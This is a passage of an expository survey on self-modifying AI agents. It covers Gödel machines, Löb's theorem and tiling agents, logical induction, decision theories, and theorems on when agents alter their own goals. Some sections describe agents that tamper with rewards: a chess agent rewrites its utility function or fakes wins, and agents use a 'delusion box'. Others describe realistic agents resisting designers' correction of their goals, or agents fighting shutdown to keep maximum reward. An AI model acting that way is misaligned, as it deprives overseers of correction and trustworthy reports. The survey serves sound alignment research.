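Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, tried to turn the design into a working program. His paper with Schmidhuber, "A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations", appeared in the conference proceedings *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). As far as they knew, nobody had yet fully implemented a Gödel machine. They had built a virtual machine, a simulated computer for a programming language in which programs can inspect and change themselves, and were still working on the rest.

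They found three obstacles in the original specification. The utility function adds up rewards by time step, which is awkward to program. The target theorem doesn't specify how switchbit and switchprog are connected. It's also unclear how to store the environment, the length of the machine's life and the reward function in the machine's memory.

To solve these problems, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber use continuations, which are explicit descriptions of what a program will do next. Their revised target theorem is

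u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {run the scheduler})

where the scheduler is the program that divides time between the solver and the searcher. The function u on both sides must be the one the machine has now. If the machine used the utility function of the rewritten version, it could justify almost any rewrite by installing a function that gives higher numbers.

The machine could look for a proof in two ways. It could propose a rewrite, choose a time t far enough ahead, and evaluate both futures on a copy of its state until it has an answer or reaches time t. Or it could derive theorems from the axioms and check whether any has the right form.

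Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe adding a proof searcher to an existing solver as always harmless, but it slows the solver permanently if the searcher never finds a proof. Before the first rewrite, the searcher uses a fixed share of the computing time, perhaps 50 percent. They argue that a computer twice as fast makes up for this, but without a searcher the original solver could run twice as many steps on that same computer. They do warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a poor program.

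In the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Steunebrink considered one technical problem solved, which was how to let a machine inspect itself at any moment it chooses. He contrasted this with a machine that can adjust its own settings without restriction, but only at 2:00 every night. His system, Sleight, divides a program into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave the program about 50 million chances per second to begin inspecting itself. Sleight therefore let a program act on a proof almost immediately, but it did not supply the proof.

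The complete Gödel machine was still under construction in October 2013. Steunebrink was working on a description of Sleight's own rules that a program running on Sleight could reason about. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are usually designed for facts that stay fixed while they run, and in a Gödel machine those facts include the prover's own changing memory. Muehlhauser also records Steunebrink's doubts that anyone could simply start such a program and wait for it to improve itself. Steunebrink thought that people might have to raise these systems more like children, with occasional tests and corrections, and he was working on a second design based on that idea.

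## Tiling agents and the problem of trusting a successor

An agent that acts only on proofs may have to decide whether to approve a successor whose proofs it hasn't seen. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) examines whether the agent can approve a successor that uses the same standard of proof. In the simplest version of the problem it can't, because of Löb's theorem (1955). A Gödel machine faces the same problem when a rewrite leaves it free to make further rewrites.

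A tiling agent approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with the same goals. Those agents approve further similar ones, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines the idea more generally. An agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if the first wouldn't prefer to modify the second, given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties always trusts its later self, and so never has a motive to change them. Whether this holds depends on which modifications are available. A robot whose only alternative route planner is worse than its current one has no motive to switch, but it might have one if it could write its own planner.

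A property rarely tiles by itself. Whether a delivery robot keeps its speed limit depends on its utility function, its beliefs about accidents and how it makes decisions, so these have to persist too. Tiling also doesn't make an agent safe, since a robot that wanted to run people over could preserve that goal. Demski and colleagues apply the same definition to people, asking when a person has good reason to leave an AI system as it is, and when an AI system would be content to let a person modify it or shut it down.

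### What the agent has to prove

Suppose a robot M₁ uses a formal system S, which consists of axioms and rules of proof and includes basic arithmetic. M₁'s goal G is that no robot ever hits anyone, and it performs an action b only if it has proved in S that b leads to G. M₁ is considering handing control to M₂, which follows the same rule but has a faster computer and searches for proofs more cleverly.

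M₁ can't work out in advance everything M₂ will do. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), argue that theories of self-improvement should use models that respect this limit. The usual model of expected utility maximization does not, because the agent evaluates a successor by working through its possible actions. An agent that uses proofs can instead reason about all of them at once:

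1. M₂ will perform an action b only if it has found a proof in S that b leads to G.
2. If S contains a proof that b leads to G, then b does lead to G.
3. Therefore, whatever M₂ does will lead to G.

M₁ can establish the first step by reading M₂'s code. The second step is difficult because it covers proofs that M₁ will never see. When M₁ itself acts on a proof in S, it has that particular proof, so it doesn't need the general statement. It would not need that statement for M₂ either if M₂ submitted each proof for checking before acting.

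### Löb's theorem

Let □φ mean that S contains a proof of the statement φ. The second step then requires M₁ to prove □φ → φ for every φ of the form "b leads to G". Löb's theorem is:

If S ⊢ □φ → φ, then S ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In words, if S proves the statement "if S proves φ, then φ is true", then S proves φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. Then □φ → φ means that S is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

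The derivation needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- If S proves a statement, S also proves that it has a proof of that statement.
- S can prove that the first fact holds for any given statement: □φ → □□φ.
- S can prove that its theorems combine in the usual way. If it proves an implication and the first half of it, it proves the second half.

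It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Let ψ be the sentence "if S proves this sentence, then φ", which we can write in arithmetic using Gödel's methods. Now suppose S proves □φ → φ.

1. S can reason that if it proves ψ, it also proves that it proves ψ. Combining these two theorems gives φ, so □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is just ψ written out, so S has now proved ψ.
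4. S therefore also proves □ψ.
5. Steps 2 and 4 together give φ.

If M₁ could prove the second step of its argument for every action, S would also prove that every action leads to G, including driving into a crowd, and M₁ would approve anything. If S doesn't have this defect, M₁ can't complete the argument, even if S is entirely reliable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. An engineer who reasons in a stronger system may be able to see that M₂ is safe even though M₁ can't.

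Restricting M₂ to short proofs doesn't remove the difficulty. For any fixed length, M₁ could list every proof up to that length and check that none leads to a false conclusion about M₂'s actions, but it would then have to do all of M₂'s searching in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, based on work by Andrew Critch. It applies to programs that cooperate if they find a proof of length at most k that the other will cooperate. When two copies of such a program meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and the bounded theorem implies that such a proof exists once k is large enough. The copies therefore cooperate without a separate reason for trust, because of the same theorem that prevents a robot from approving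 its successor.

### Successors with weaker systems

M₁ can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let S₁ be S₀ plus the axiom that everything S₀ proves is true. S₂ adds the same axiom about S₁, and so on. A robot that uses S₅ can prove that a successor using S₄ will act only on true statements. That successor can approve one that uses S₃, and the fifth successor in the chain uses S₀. It can still approve successors that use fragments of arithmetic, but each one uses a weaker fragment than the last.

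The designers could start at a higher level, such as S₁₀₀₀. A robot that modifies itself once a week would then take about 19 years to reach S₀, but one that has edited its trigger condition and makes 10,000 modifications a year would get there in about five weeks. The designers could also start at an infinite level, with a system that contains all of S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. The robot could then approve a successor at any finite level, but it would have to choose one, and only finitely many steps down would remain after that. Higher infinite levels also run out, because any descending sequence of these levels ends after finitely many steps.

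The lost strength may matter little in practice. Proving that a route planner avoids collisions would rarely require axioms about hundreds of levels of trust, and designers can easily write a million levels into the design. But they then have to choose in advance how many modifications to allow, and the agent never approves a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

### Chains that don't run out

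Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present constructions that avoid the obstacle, but acknowledge that these only partly answer the underlying question. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of these constructions as producing an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength. It calls the constructions clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor".

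A sequence of this kind can use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than arithmetic. All the proofs in ZFC can be numbered, and K is the number of the first one that proves a contradiction, if any does. Mathematicians generally believe that K doesn't exist, but arithmetic can't prove this. Agent n uses arithmetic plus the axiom that if K exists, arithmetic has at least K − n levels of consistency. One level means that arithmetic is consistent, two levels mean that it stays consistent when the statement that it is consistent is added as an axiom, and so on.

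Agent n can prove that agent n + 1's system is consistent by considering two cases. If K exists, agent n can check the first n proofs and confirm that K is larger than n. That leaves at least one level, which is enough to show that a system claiming one level fewer is consistent. If K doesn't exist, ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves all of agent n + 1's axioms, so that agent's system is consistent too.

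Consistency is enough for a goal such as never hitting anyone, at least in a world that follows known, computable rules. If a collision were going to happen, one could prove it in arithmetic by calculating the world's states up to that moment, so a consistent system couldn't also prove that no collision ever happens.

The chain of successors never ends, but each agent's trust in the next depends on a countdown from a number that probably doesn't exist. Each agent's axioms also differ slightly from its successor's, so no agent approves an exact copy of itself.

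Another construction, known as parametric polymorphism, lets all the agents use the same axioms. The system contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, along with this rule of trust:

If κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Suppose M₂ acts only if it has proved that it will hit nobody for the next κ steps. M₁ can conclude only that M₂ will hit nobody for κ − 1 steps. But M₁ takes one step itself before handing over, and if it proves that this step is safe, it has a guarantee for κ steps in total. That meets M₁'s own standard, so it can approve M₂, and M₂ can approve its own successor in the same way.

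The rule avoids the contradiction because it is true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the rule is trivially true. If κ is 1, it relies only on the system being right when κ is 0, and so on. An engineer who follows this reasoning can conclude that the robots will never hit anyone, because the guarantee holds for every κ. The robots can't conclude this, since each one only proves a statement about κ steps.

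Both approaches suit goals that consist of avoiding something. Agents with more general trust in their successors can fail at goals that require something to happen eventually. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel but has no deadline. It could reason that its successor will act only after proving that the parcel will be delivered, so it can safely wait. The successor can reason the same way about its own successor, and no robot ever delivers the parcel. MIRI researchers call this the procrastination paradox. It shows that a formalism can overcome the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem and still make an agent trust its successors too much. A deadline prevents the paradox, because the last robot before the deadline can't pass the task on.

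*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests restricting the successor instead. If M₂ can think but not act, M₁ can consider each recommended action separately rather than approve all of M₂'s future judgements at once. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. The designers get a safer agent but lose some of the benefit of a faster one, because M₁ remains involved in every action.

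Another approach is to change the logic. The derivation of Löb's theorem uses the three conditions and a self-referential sentence, so a logic that lets the agent trust its own conclusions has to give up at least one of these. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include sentences about themselves. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper presents two alternatives that avoid the problem and still give a plausible account of human-like knowledge and belief. They might describe an agent that trusts itself, but the agent would still need a decision rule that leads it to approve good successors.

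### Probabilities instead of proofs

Most agents have to act on uncertain beliefs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Demski and colleagues note that he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent tiles.

Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in the same year how an agent could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In their framework, if the agent gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, it is certain that it does so, but it can't be certain of the exact value. An example is the sentence "the agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the probability were below one half, the agent would be certain of that, so it would have to give the sentence a probability of 1. If it were above one half, the agent would be certain that the sentence was false and would have to give it a probability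 of 0. The only consistent value is exactly one half, and the agent stays unsure which side of one half it is on. This slight uncertainty about itself prevents the paradox. Demski and colleagues add that no real computer could carry out the method.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a related device called a reflective oracle, which programs can query about the behaviour of other programs, including themselves. The earlier program Contrary, which does the opposite of any prediction about it, doesn't defeat such an oracle. If Contrary queries whether it is more likely than not to rewrite itself, the oracle returns a random answer, and Contrary rewrites itself half the time. Using this kind of oracle, the paper constructs an agent that predicts its own actions and has consistent beliefs about its own policy. A computer can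 approximate the oracle with answers that eventually stop changing, but there is no general way to tell when they have stopped. The construction removes a logical objection to self-prediction, but it doesn't show whether the agent would approve a particular modification.

### Trusting one's future beliefs

Logical induction, introduced by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, describes how an agent could form reasonable beliefs about mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove or refute, such as the claim that a given 500-digit number is prime. The method uses a market where computer programs trade bets on statements. A bet pays $1 if its statement is true, so its price serves as the agent's probability for that statement. Each day more programs join the market, and prices are set so that no program that runs reasonably fast can turn a limited stake into unlimited profit over time.

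Demski and colleagues compare this with the classical argument for obeying the laws of probability. If someone's beliefs break those laws, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that they will accept but that is certain to lose them money. But a bookmaker could exploit anyone with limited computing time by knowing every logical consequence of that person's beliefs. Logical induction therefore requires only that beliefs be hard to exploit.

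Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an agent comes to trust its own future beliefs. Let Pₙ(φ) be its probability for φ on day n, let Eₙ be its expectation on that day, and let m be a later day. Leaving out a technical detail about blurring the threshold, the property is:

Eₙ[1(φ) · 1(Pₘ(φ) > p)] ≳ p · Eₙ[1(Pₘ(φ) > p)]

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and ≳ means that any shortfall on the left disappears as n grows. If the agent supposes that on day m it will give the number a probability above 90 percent of being prime, then under that supposition it already gives a probability of at least about 90 percent. This is close to the condition under which Skyrms showed that free information never hurts. The agent doesn't need to know what it will believe or how it will reach that belief.

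The agent expects its later beliefs to be accurate only on average, and only after it has had enough time to learn. It avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because it never claims that those beliefs are certain to be right.

An agent can trust its future beliefs without trusting its future actions. A robot may be confident that next year's version will know the quickest route, and still worry that it will want to go somewhere else. The guarantee also concerns the long run. The market's early prices can be almost anything, and one bad modification may do irreversible damage before the beliefs have improved. The market also learns from statements that are eventually settled. If the robot never takes the back stairs because it thinks they are slow, nothing may ever correct its estimate of what would have happened if it had. Demski and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can't learn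 from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because no finite amount of experience contains all the change's consequences.

### Beliefs that the agent may not edit

In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski considers why an agent might need to keep itself from tampering with its beliefs. Credit assignment means working out which actions led to which rewards. A robot that predicts how long a corridor will take to cross soon learns the right answer, but if it has to choose between the corridor and the stairs, it learns only how its choice turned out. One solution is for the robot to learn a model of the building through prediction and use that model to judge actions.

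The part that chooses actions must then be unable to tamper with the part that holds beliefs. Otherwise the robot could record every late parcel as on time, and its choices would look excellent. But a protected belief system aims at accuracy while the rest of the agent aims at reward or utility, which Demski compares to two agents with different goals. If the part that chooses actions could rewrite the whole program, it might have no reason to preserve a part with a different goal. He therefore suspects that a system that needs a protected layer for its beliefs can't tile.

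This argument is informal, and there is a good reply to it. People use pocket calculators without needing the calculators to share their goals. Accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that understands this has a reason to leave its belief system alone. A belief system that can observe the agent's plans can also correct for attempts to mislead it, if its hardware and inputs remain intact.

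However, no agent can separate the two parts completely. Its computing time is limited, so it has to choose what to think about and which data to collect, and these choices should depend on its goals. An agent that decides when to learn always influences its own beliefs this way. For example, a robot that studies its routes only after easy deliveries will become overconfident, even if it never edits its beliefs directly.

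Demski also came to accept a likely exception to the claim that learning to act requires a separate model. Some methods credit each reward to all the actions before it, with less weight for older ones. This often assigns credit wrongly, but the errors may average out. He regards the success-story algorithm as progress because it doesn't need separate episodes, but considers it less rational than agents that use models.

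### Agents with nothing to gain from changing themselves

*Understanding Trust* contains tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. Proving them first required a decision rule that doesn't recommend its own replacement, and many rules fail this test.

In one example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $100, but only if she predicts that it would have paid her after heads. Before the toss, being the sort of agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, an agent that considers only its current situation will refuse, because paying would only lose it $10. If such an agent can rewrite itself before the toss, it has a reason to become one that pays, so its decision rule doesn't tile.

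Updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, avoids this. The agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before finding out which situation it was in, so it pays the $10 without first rewriting itself.

Demski and colleagues begin with UDT 1.1, which chooses the agent's whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what the agent does and not on how its program works. Every policy that includes self-modification is then equally as good as another that produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. We learn little about trust from this result, though, because one calculation fixes every action and leaves no later decision to trust.

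The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions and forgets its first choice before making the second. It earns $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, its expected earnings are $4 for pressing red and $2 for pressing green. It may therefore press red both times, and would benefit from being modified to press green instead.

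The paper's main theorem covers UDT 1.0 agents that don't have this problem. Suppose a robot leaving the depot could now fix what it will do at a later junction, by installing the rule "take the stairs". The proof compares this with leaving the later choice open:

1. Fixing the choice is worth as much as making the same outward move now and taking the stairs later. Say that this is worth 8.
2. It can't be worth more than the best combination of a move now and a choice later. Say that this is worth 9.
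3. The robot knows that its later self will choose by the same decision rule, and expects that choice to achieve the 9.
4. Leaving the choice open is therefore at least as good as fixing it.

The robot doesn't have to know what it will choose at the junction, so the theorem allows for a future self that the robot can't predict. This is an advance on agents that must prove their successors right, but the assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one response and can't lead to further modifications. The third step also requires the robot to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew that choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and think it comes close to breaking the requirement that the successor be unpredictable.

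The theorem also only rules out a strict preference for self-modification. If fixing the best choice now is worth exactly as much as leaving it open, the agent may do either, and an engineer can't predict which without knowing how the agent breaks ties.

A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the third step. If the robot's estimate of its later choice may be too low by up to ε, self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. So the robot has no reason to modify itself if doing so would lose more than ε in value. For example, if ε is 0.1 and installing a rule would lose deliveries worth 0.2, the robot leaves its later choice open. The follow-up doesn't show that a real agent can make ε small, and it states that its result doesn't guarantee tiling.

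Demski and colleagues want to replace these assumptions with an account of how an agent with limited computing time forms its estimates. They start from logical induction, but it doesn't yet provide what UDT needs, because an updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are close to arbitrary. They want the agent to act on later evidence unless it has a good reason not to. In one version of the coin example, the agent sees some practice tosses of a possibly biased coin. The agent should take those tosses into account if the predictor does, and then pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If she ignores them, the agent should too.

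The agent's beliefs change as it thinks, even without new observations from outside, so its whole belief state has to serve as an observation. This causes another difficulty, because a sentence describing that state is far longer than any sentence to which the agent currently assigns a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified form of logical induction to deal with this. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, it would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they haven't proved one.

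### Whether real agents face the obstacle

Hardly any working AI system decides what to do by searching for formal proofs, so one can object that the Löbian obstacle concerns agents nobody will build. Fallenstein and Soares agree that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but they defend the model as the best one available for studying how an agent can judge a successor whose actions it can't predict. On this view, the obstacle is a test case for any form of self-trust. An agent that relies on experiments instead of proofs must still use its present methods to judge whether its successor will design good experiments and interpret them correctly. The theorems about UDT partly support this defence, because they don't involve Löb's theorem but still need an assumption about how well the agent can judge its own later decisions.

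*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more practical approach, replacing full certification of a successor with approximate trust over a limited period. The agent then doesn't need a proof that no consistent system can give. But it has no assurance about harm that appears after the period ends, so the choice of period matters as much as the quality of the test.

Approximate trust becomes riskier the more often an agent changes. If each modification has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that those goals will survive a million modifications is about 37 percent. Supporters of proof-based methods argue that ordinary testing can't provide the reliability that so many changes would require.

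Designers can avoid much of the problem by not letting the agent change the outer loop that decides which changes to accept. The agent then doesn't have to approve a new standard of judgement, and the designers have to justify only one. The Löbian obstacle matters mainly for agents that can rewrite this loop, so some researchers would rather concentrate on systems that can't. It is still an open question whether such systems could become as capable as fully self-modifying ones.

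## When an agent has reason to change its own policy or goals

An agent that can rewrite its goal could replace it with one that is trivially easy to achieve. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. Its designers want it to find good moves. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. After sending this command, the agent gets maximum utility whatever happens on the board and only has to prevent anyone from reversing the change.

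In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent would not change its goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future versions also pursue it. Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

### Goals as part of an action

The model represents a change of goal by replacing the policy name in each two-part action with a utility function. The action becomes aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ is still the move in the world and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function the agent uses to choose its next action.

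In the standard model, an agent that can adopt any goal can bring about any behaviour, just as if it chose its policy directly, because every policy is optimal for some goal. For example, a policy that makes a robot drive in circles is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 whenever the latest move matches that policy and 0 otherwise.

The model also assumes modification independence, which means that the agent's percepts and utility may depend on its actions in the world and on earlier percepts, but not on which policies or goals it has selected. A modification therefore matters only through the behaviour it produces. Designers could instead add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, but they may want to allow some changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way, and a penalty that exempts only those would be hard to write.

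### Three ways to evaluate a change

The three agents that Everitt and colleagues define all add up discounted future utility. They differ in which utility function they apply to the future and which policy they expect to be in charge:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and predicts it as if its present policy would always remain in charge.
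- A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but it predicts what the policy it is about to install will do.

The value of an action at time t is then:

Hedonistic: E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)]

Ignorant: E[uₜ + γV(π)]

Realistic: E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)]

V is the value of everything that follows, calculated by the same rule, and the policy in brackets is the one the agent expects to use. The hedonistic agent, as defined here, also overlooks the change in its policy, but it would modify itself even if it took this change into account.

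Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 earns a utility of 0.5 per step from its deliveries. Continuing forever is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 5. The robot has three options. It can continue along the corridor. It can take a shortcut over a high door sill, which raises its utility in this step to 0.8, but the jolt destroys its route planner and it never delivers anything again. Or it can continue along the corridor while adopting a utility function that gives 1 to everything. It then has no reason to deliver parcels, so it stands still.

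| Option | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, no change | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shortcut that destroys the planner | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| Corridor, with a goal that gives 1 to everything | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic robot changes its goal, because it then counts every step as 1. The ignorant robot takes the shortcut because it expects its present policy to keep making deliveries afterwards, so it calculates 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3. The realistic robot stays in the corridor. By the original utility function, the hedonistic robot's choice earns 0.5, the ignorant robot's 0.8 and the realistic robot's 5, as the last column shows.

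### What the theorems guarantee

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for hedonistic agents, a policy that always selects the constant utility function is optimal after any history. Its value is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, whatever the agent does in the world. The agent can therefore perform arbitrarily badly by its original goal. In the worst case, it tries only to survive so that it can keep receiving maximum utility, and people may struggle to stop it. It might instead not care whether anyone switches it off. The theorem doesn't determine which will happen.

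The theorem for ignorant agents compares two policies that differ only in the modification they make at one step. An ignorant agent assigns both policies the same value, so an optimal ignorant agent may modify itself at any time or never. The robot in the example had a reason to damage itself only because the damage came with a faster route. Designers can easily build an ignorant agent by accident, because in the standard model no action affects the agent itself.

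For realistic agents, the theorem assumes that the first policy is optimal by the realistic measure. Every policy that the agent later installs then chooses actions as good as those the first policy would have chosen in the same situation, judged by the first utility function:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

Here, h is any history that the agent's own choices can lead to. The proof goes step by step through the agent's life:

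1. The first policy is optimal by assumption.
2. Suppose that the policy in charge at time t is still choosing optimally, and that it could install a successor that would act badly after some percept.
3. The agent gives every percept some probability, so the bad action lowers the expected value of installing this successor.
4. Installing the first policy instead would be at least as good after every other percept and better after this one.
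5. An agent that chooses optimally therefore doesn't install the successor, and whatever it does install also chooses optimally.

The successor may still act badly in situations that the agent will never reach. For example, a robot could install a planner that fails on the fourth floor if none of its plans would take the robot there.

Everitt and colleagues call it nearly tautological that realistic agents perform well, because these agents maximize the same quantity that defines good performance. The theorem shows that this holds even when they can modify themselves without limit. It also implies that if the designers made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent has reason to resist their attempts to correct it, and an agent still learning its goal may have reason to stop learning.

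A realistic agent may also switch off its own exploration. Designers often make a learning agent try actions that look inferior, because otherwise it may never discover that its model of the world is wrong. These actions usually lower the agent's expected utility, as judged by its current beliefs. If the robot's program makes it take a random turn at every twentieth junction, the robot can expect to deliver more by deleting that rule.

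### Agents that others can read, pay or damage

The chess agent could also cheat by altering the chess program to always report a win, without changing its own utility function. The theorem for realistic agents doesn't rule this out, because it covers changes to the utility function but not to the percepts that the function takes as input.

Two earlier papers examine agents whose code and inputs are part of the world. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) considers agents modelled on AIXI that can change their own code, in an environment that can read the code but not alter it. The paper introduces an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than it could earn in any other way, but only by modifying itself so that it can only take some default action from then on. An agent that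 maximizes utility accepts the offer.

If somebody offers the delivery robot a reward of 1 per step forever in return for becoming a simpleton, the offer is worth 10 and continuing to work is worth 5. If accepting a false offer would leave it with no reward, the robot should accept once it considers the offer more than 50 percent likely to be genuine. If it is wrong, it can no longer correct the mistake. The offer violates modification independence because the environment rewards the modification itself, so even a realistic robot has a strict reason to destroy its own abilities.

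Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, add a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its own observations. They argue, without a complete proof, that an agent that seeks reward will use the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1. They can also say when. If P is the probability the agent gives to the existence of such a box, and r is the average reward it expects without using it, the agent starts using the box no later than when

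P > 1/(2 − r)

If the agent's average reward without the box is 0.5, it uses the box by the time it is more than 67 percent sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, the threshold is 91 percent. A higher reward without the box can therefore delay the agent's use of it but can't prevent it. An agent that values knowledge prefers observations it didn't predict. It wouldn't use the box consistently, because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself.

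Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code as well. An agent that already shows itself the maximum reward can lose it only if something changes its program. They argue that, in a simplified case, such an agent has the same best policy as one whose only goal is to keep its original code. An agent with that goal may stop exploring. If the environment deletes its program for one step whenever it tries a certain action, the agent eventually stops trying that action, so it won't notice if the danger later disappears.

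### Hibbard's proof

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) tries to remove the motive for self-deception by defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his examples, the agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses a variable in the environment. It averages 0.875 if it keeps watching the variable and 0.5 if it overwrites its observations, so it keeps watching. But an agent that can edit its utility function might replace it with one that rewards self-deception, so Hibbard also needed to show that it wouldn't.

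His agent also selects a move and its next policy together, and it evaluates them as a realistic agent does. Switching to another policy can never be strictly better for it than keeping the present one. If it were, the other policy would still be ahead after at least one possible observation. Both policies yield the same utility up to that point, so the other policy's next choice would have to be worth more than the present policy's. That is impossible because the present policy, by definition, always makes the choice worth most.

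The proof assumes a constant discount factor, an environment that can neither read nor change the agent's program, and an agent that changes its policy only when the new policy is strictly better. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), also assumes that the agent has the resources to carry out these calculations.

The agent can still learn under this result. Hibbard points out that an agent can't use its current predictions of the future to judge whether a different way of predicting would be more accurate. Instead, it improves its predictions by comparing them with past observations, a process that is built into the agent rather than an action it selects.

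An agent may still have to decide when to stop exploring. Hibbard gives his agents a temporary utility function that makes them explore, and then a permanent one. He suggests that an agent could time the switch itself by checking how well its model predicts. If the program simply replaced one function with the other, a realistic agent that still valued exploration would have reason to delete the replacement step before it ran. Designers could avoid this by writing a single utility function that values exploration up to the switch and useful work afterwards. The agent would then take both stages into account from the beginning.

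### One harmless policy or only harmless policies

If several options are equally good and one of them keeps the present policy, Hibbard's agent chooses that one. His proof therefore shows that some optimal policy never modifies itself, though other optimal policies may do so.

This matters most for ignorant agents. Suppose the shortcut in the earlier example gave the robot a utility of 0.5 in this step instead of 0.8. The ignorant robot would then value the corridor and the shortcut equally, at 5. It would never take the shortcut if it broke ties by avoiding change, but it might destroy its planner on any day if it broke them at random. Either way, it would be optimal by the ignorant measure. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's conclusion holds for ignorant agents too.

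The realistic robot would value the shortcut at only 0.5, so it has no tie to break there. Its remaining ties are between equally good results, such as two planners that find equally fast routes. Everitt and colleagues can therefore prove that no optimal policy makes a harmful modification, however the agent breaks ties. Engineers need this stronger result if they find a policy by search or training, because either method may return any optimal policy.

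### Small mistakes that grow

Both results require an agent that always chooses the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, drop this assumption and otherwise keep the model of realistic agents. They call an agent an ε-optimizer after a history h if the value of its choice is at most ε below the best available:

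Q(h, π(h)) ≥ maxₐ Q(h, a) − ε

With γ = 0.9 and utilities between 0 and 1, the highest possible value is 10, so ε = 0.1 is an error of one percent.

Suppose that an agent is an ε-optimizer when it starts and can then modify itself freely. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t, the policy in charge is worse than the original policy would be from that point on by an average of at most

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

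The first term grows exponentially because of discounting:

1. At the start, the agent may accept any plan whose value is within ε of the best.
2. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start.
3. The plan is therefore acceptable as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε, which allows δ to be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.
4. Each further step of delay multiplies the permitted loss by 1/γ, until the agent can lose everything.

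With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the permitted loss is 0.1 at step 1, about 0.8 at step 21 and about 2.4 at step 31. From step 45 onward, it is 10, which is the entire value of the future.

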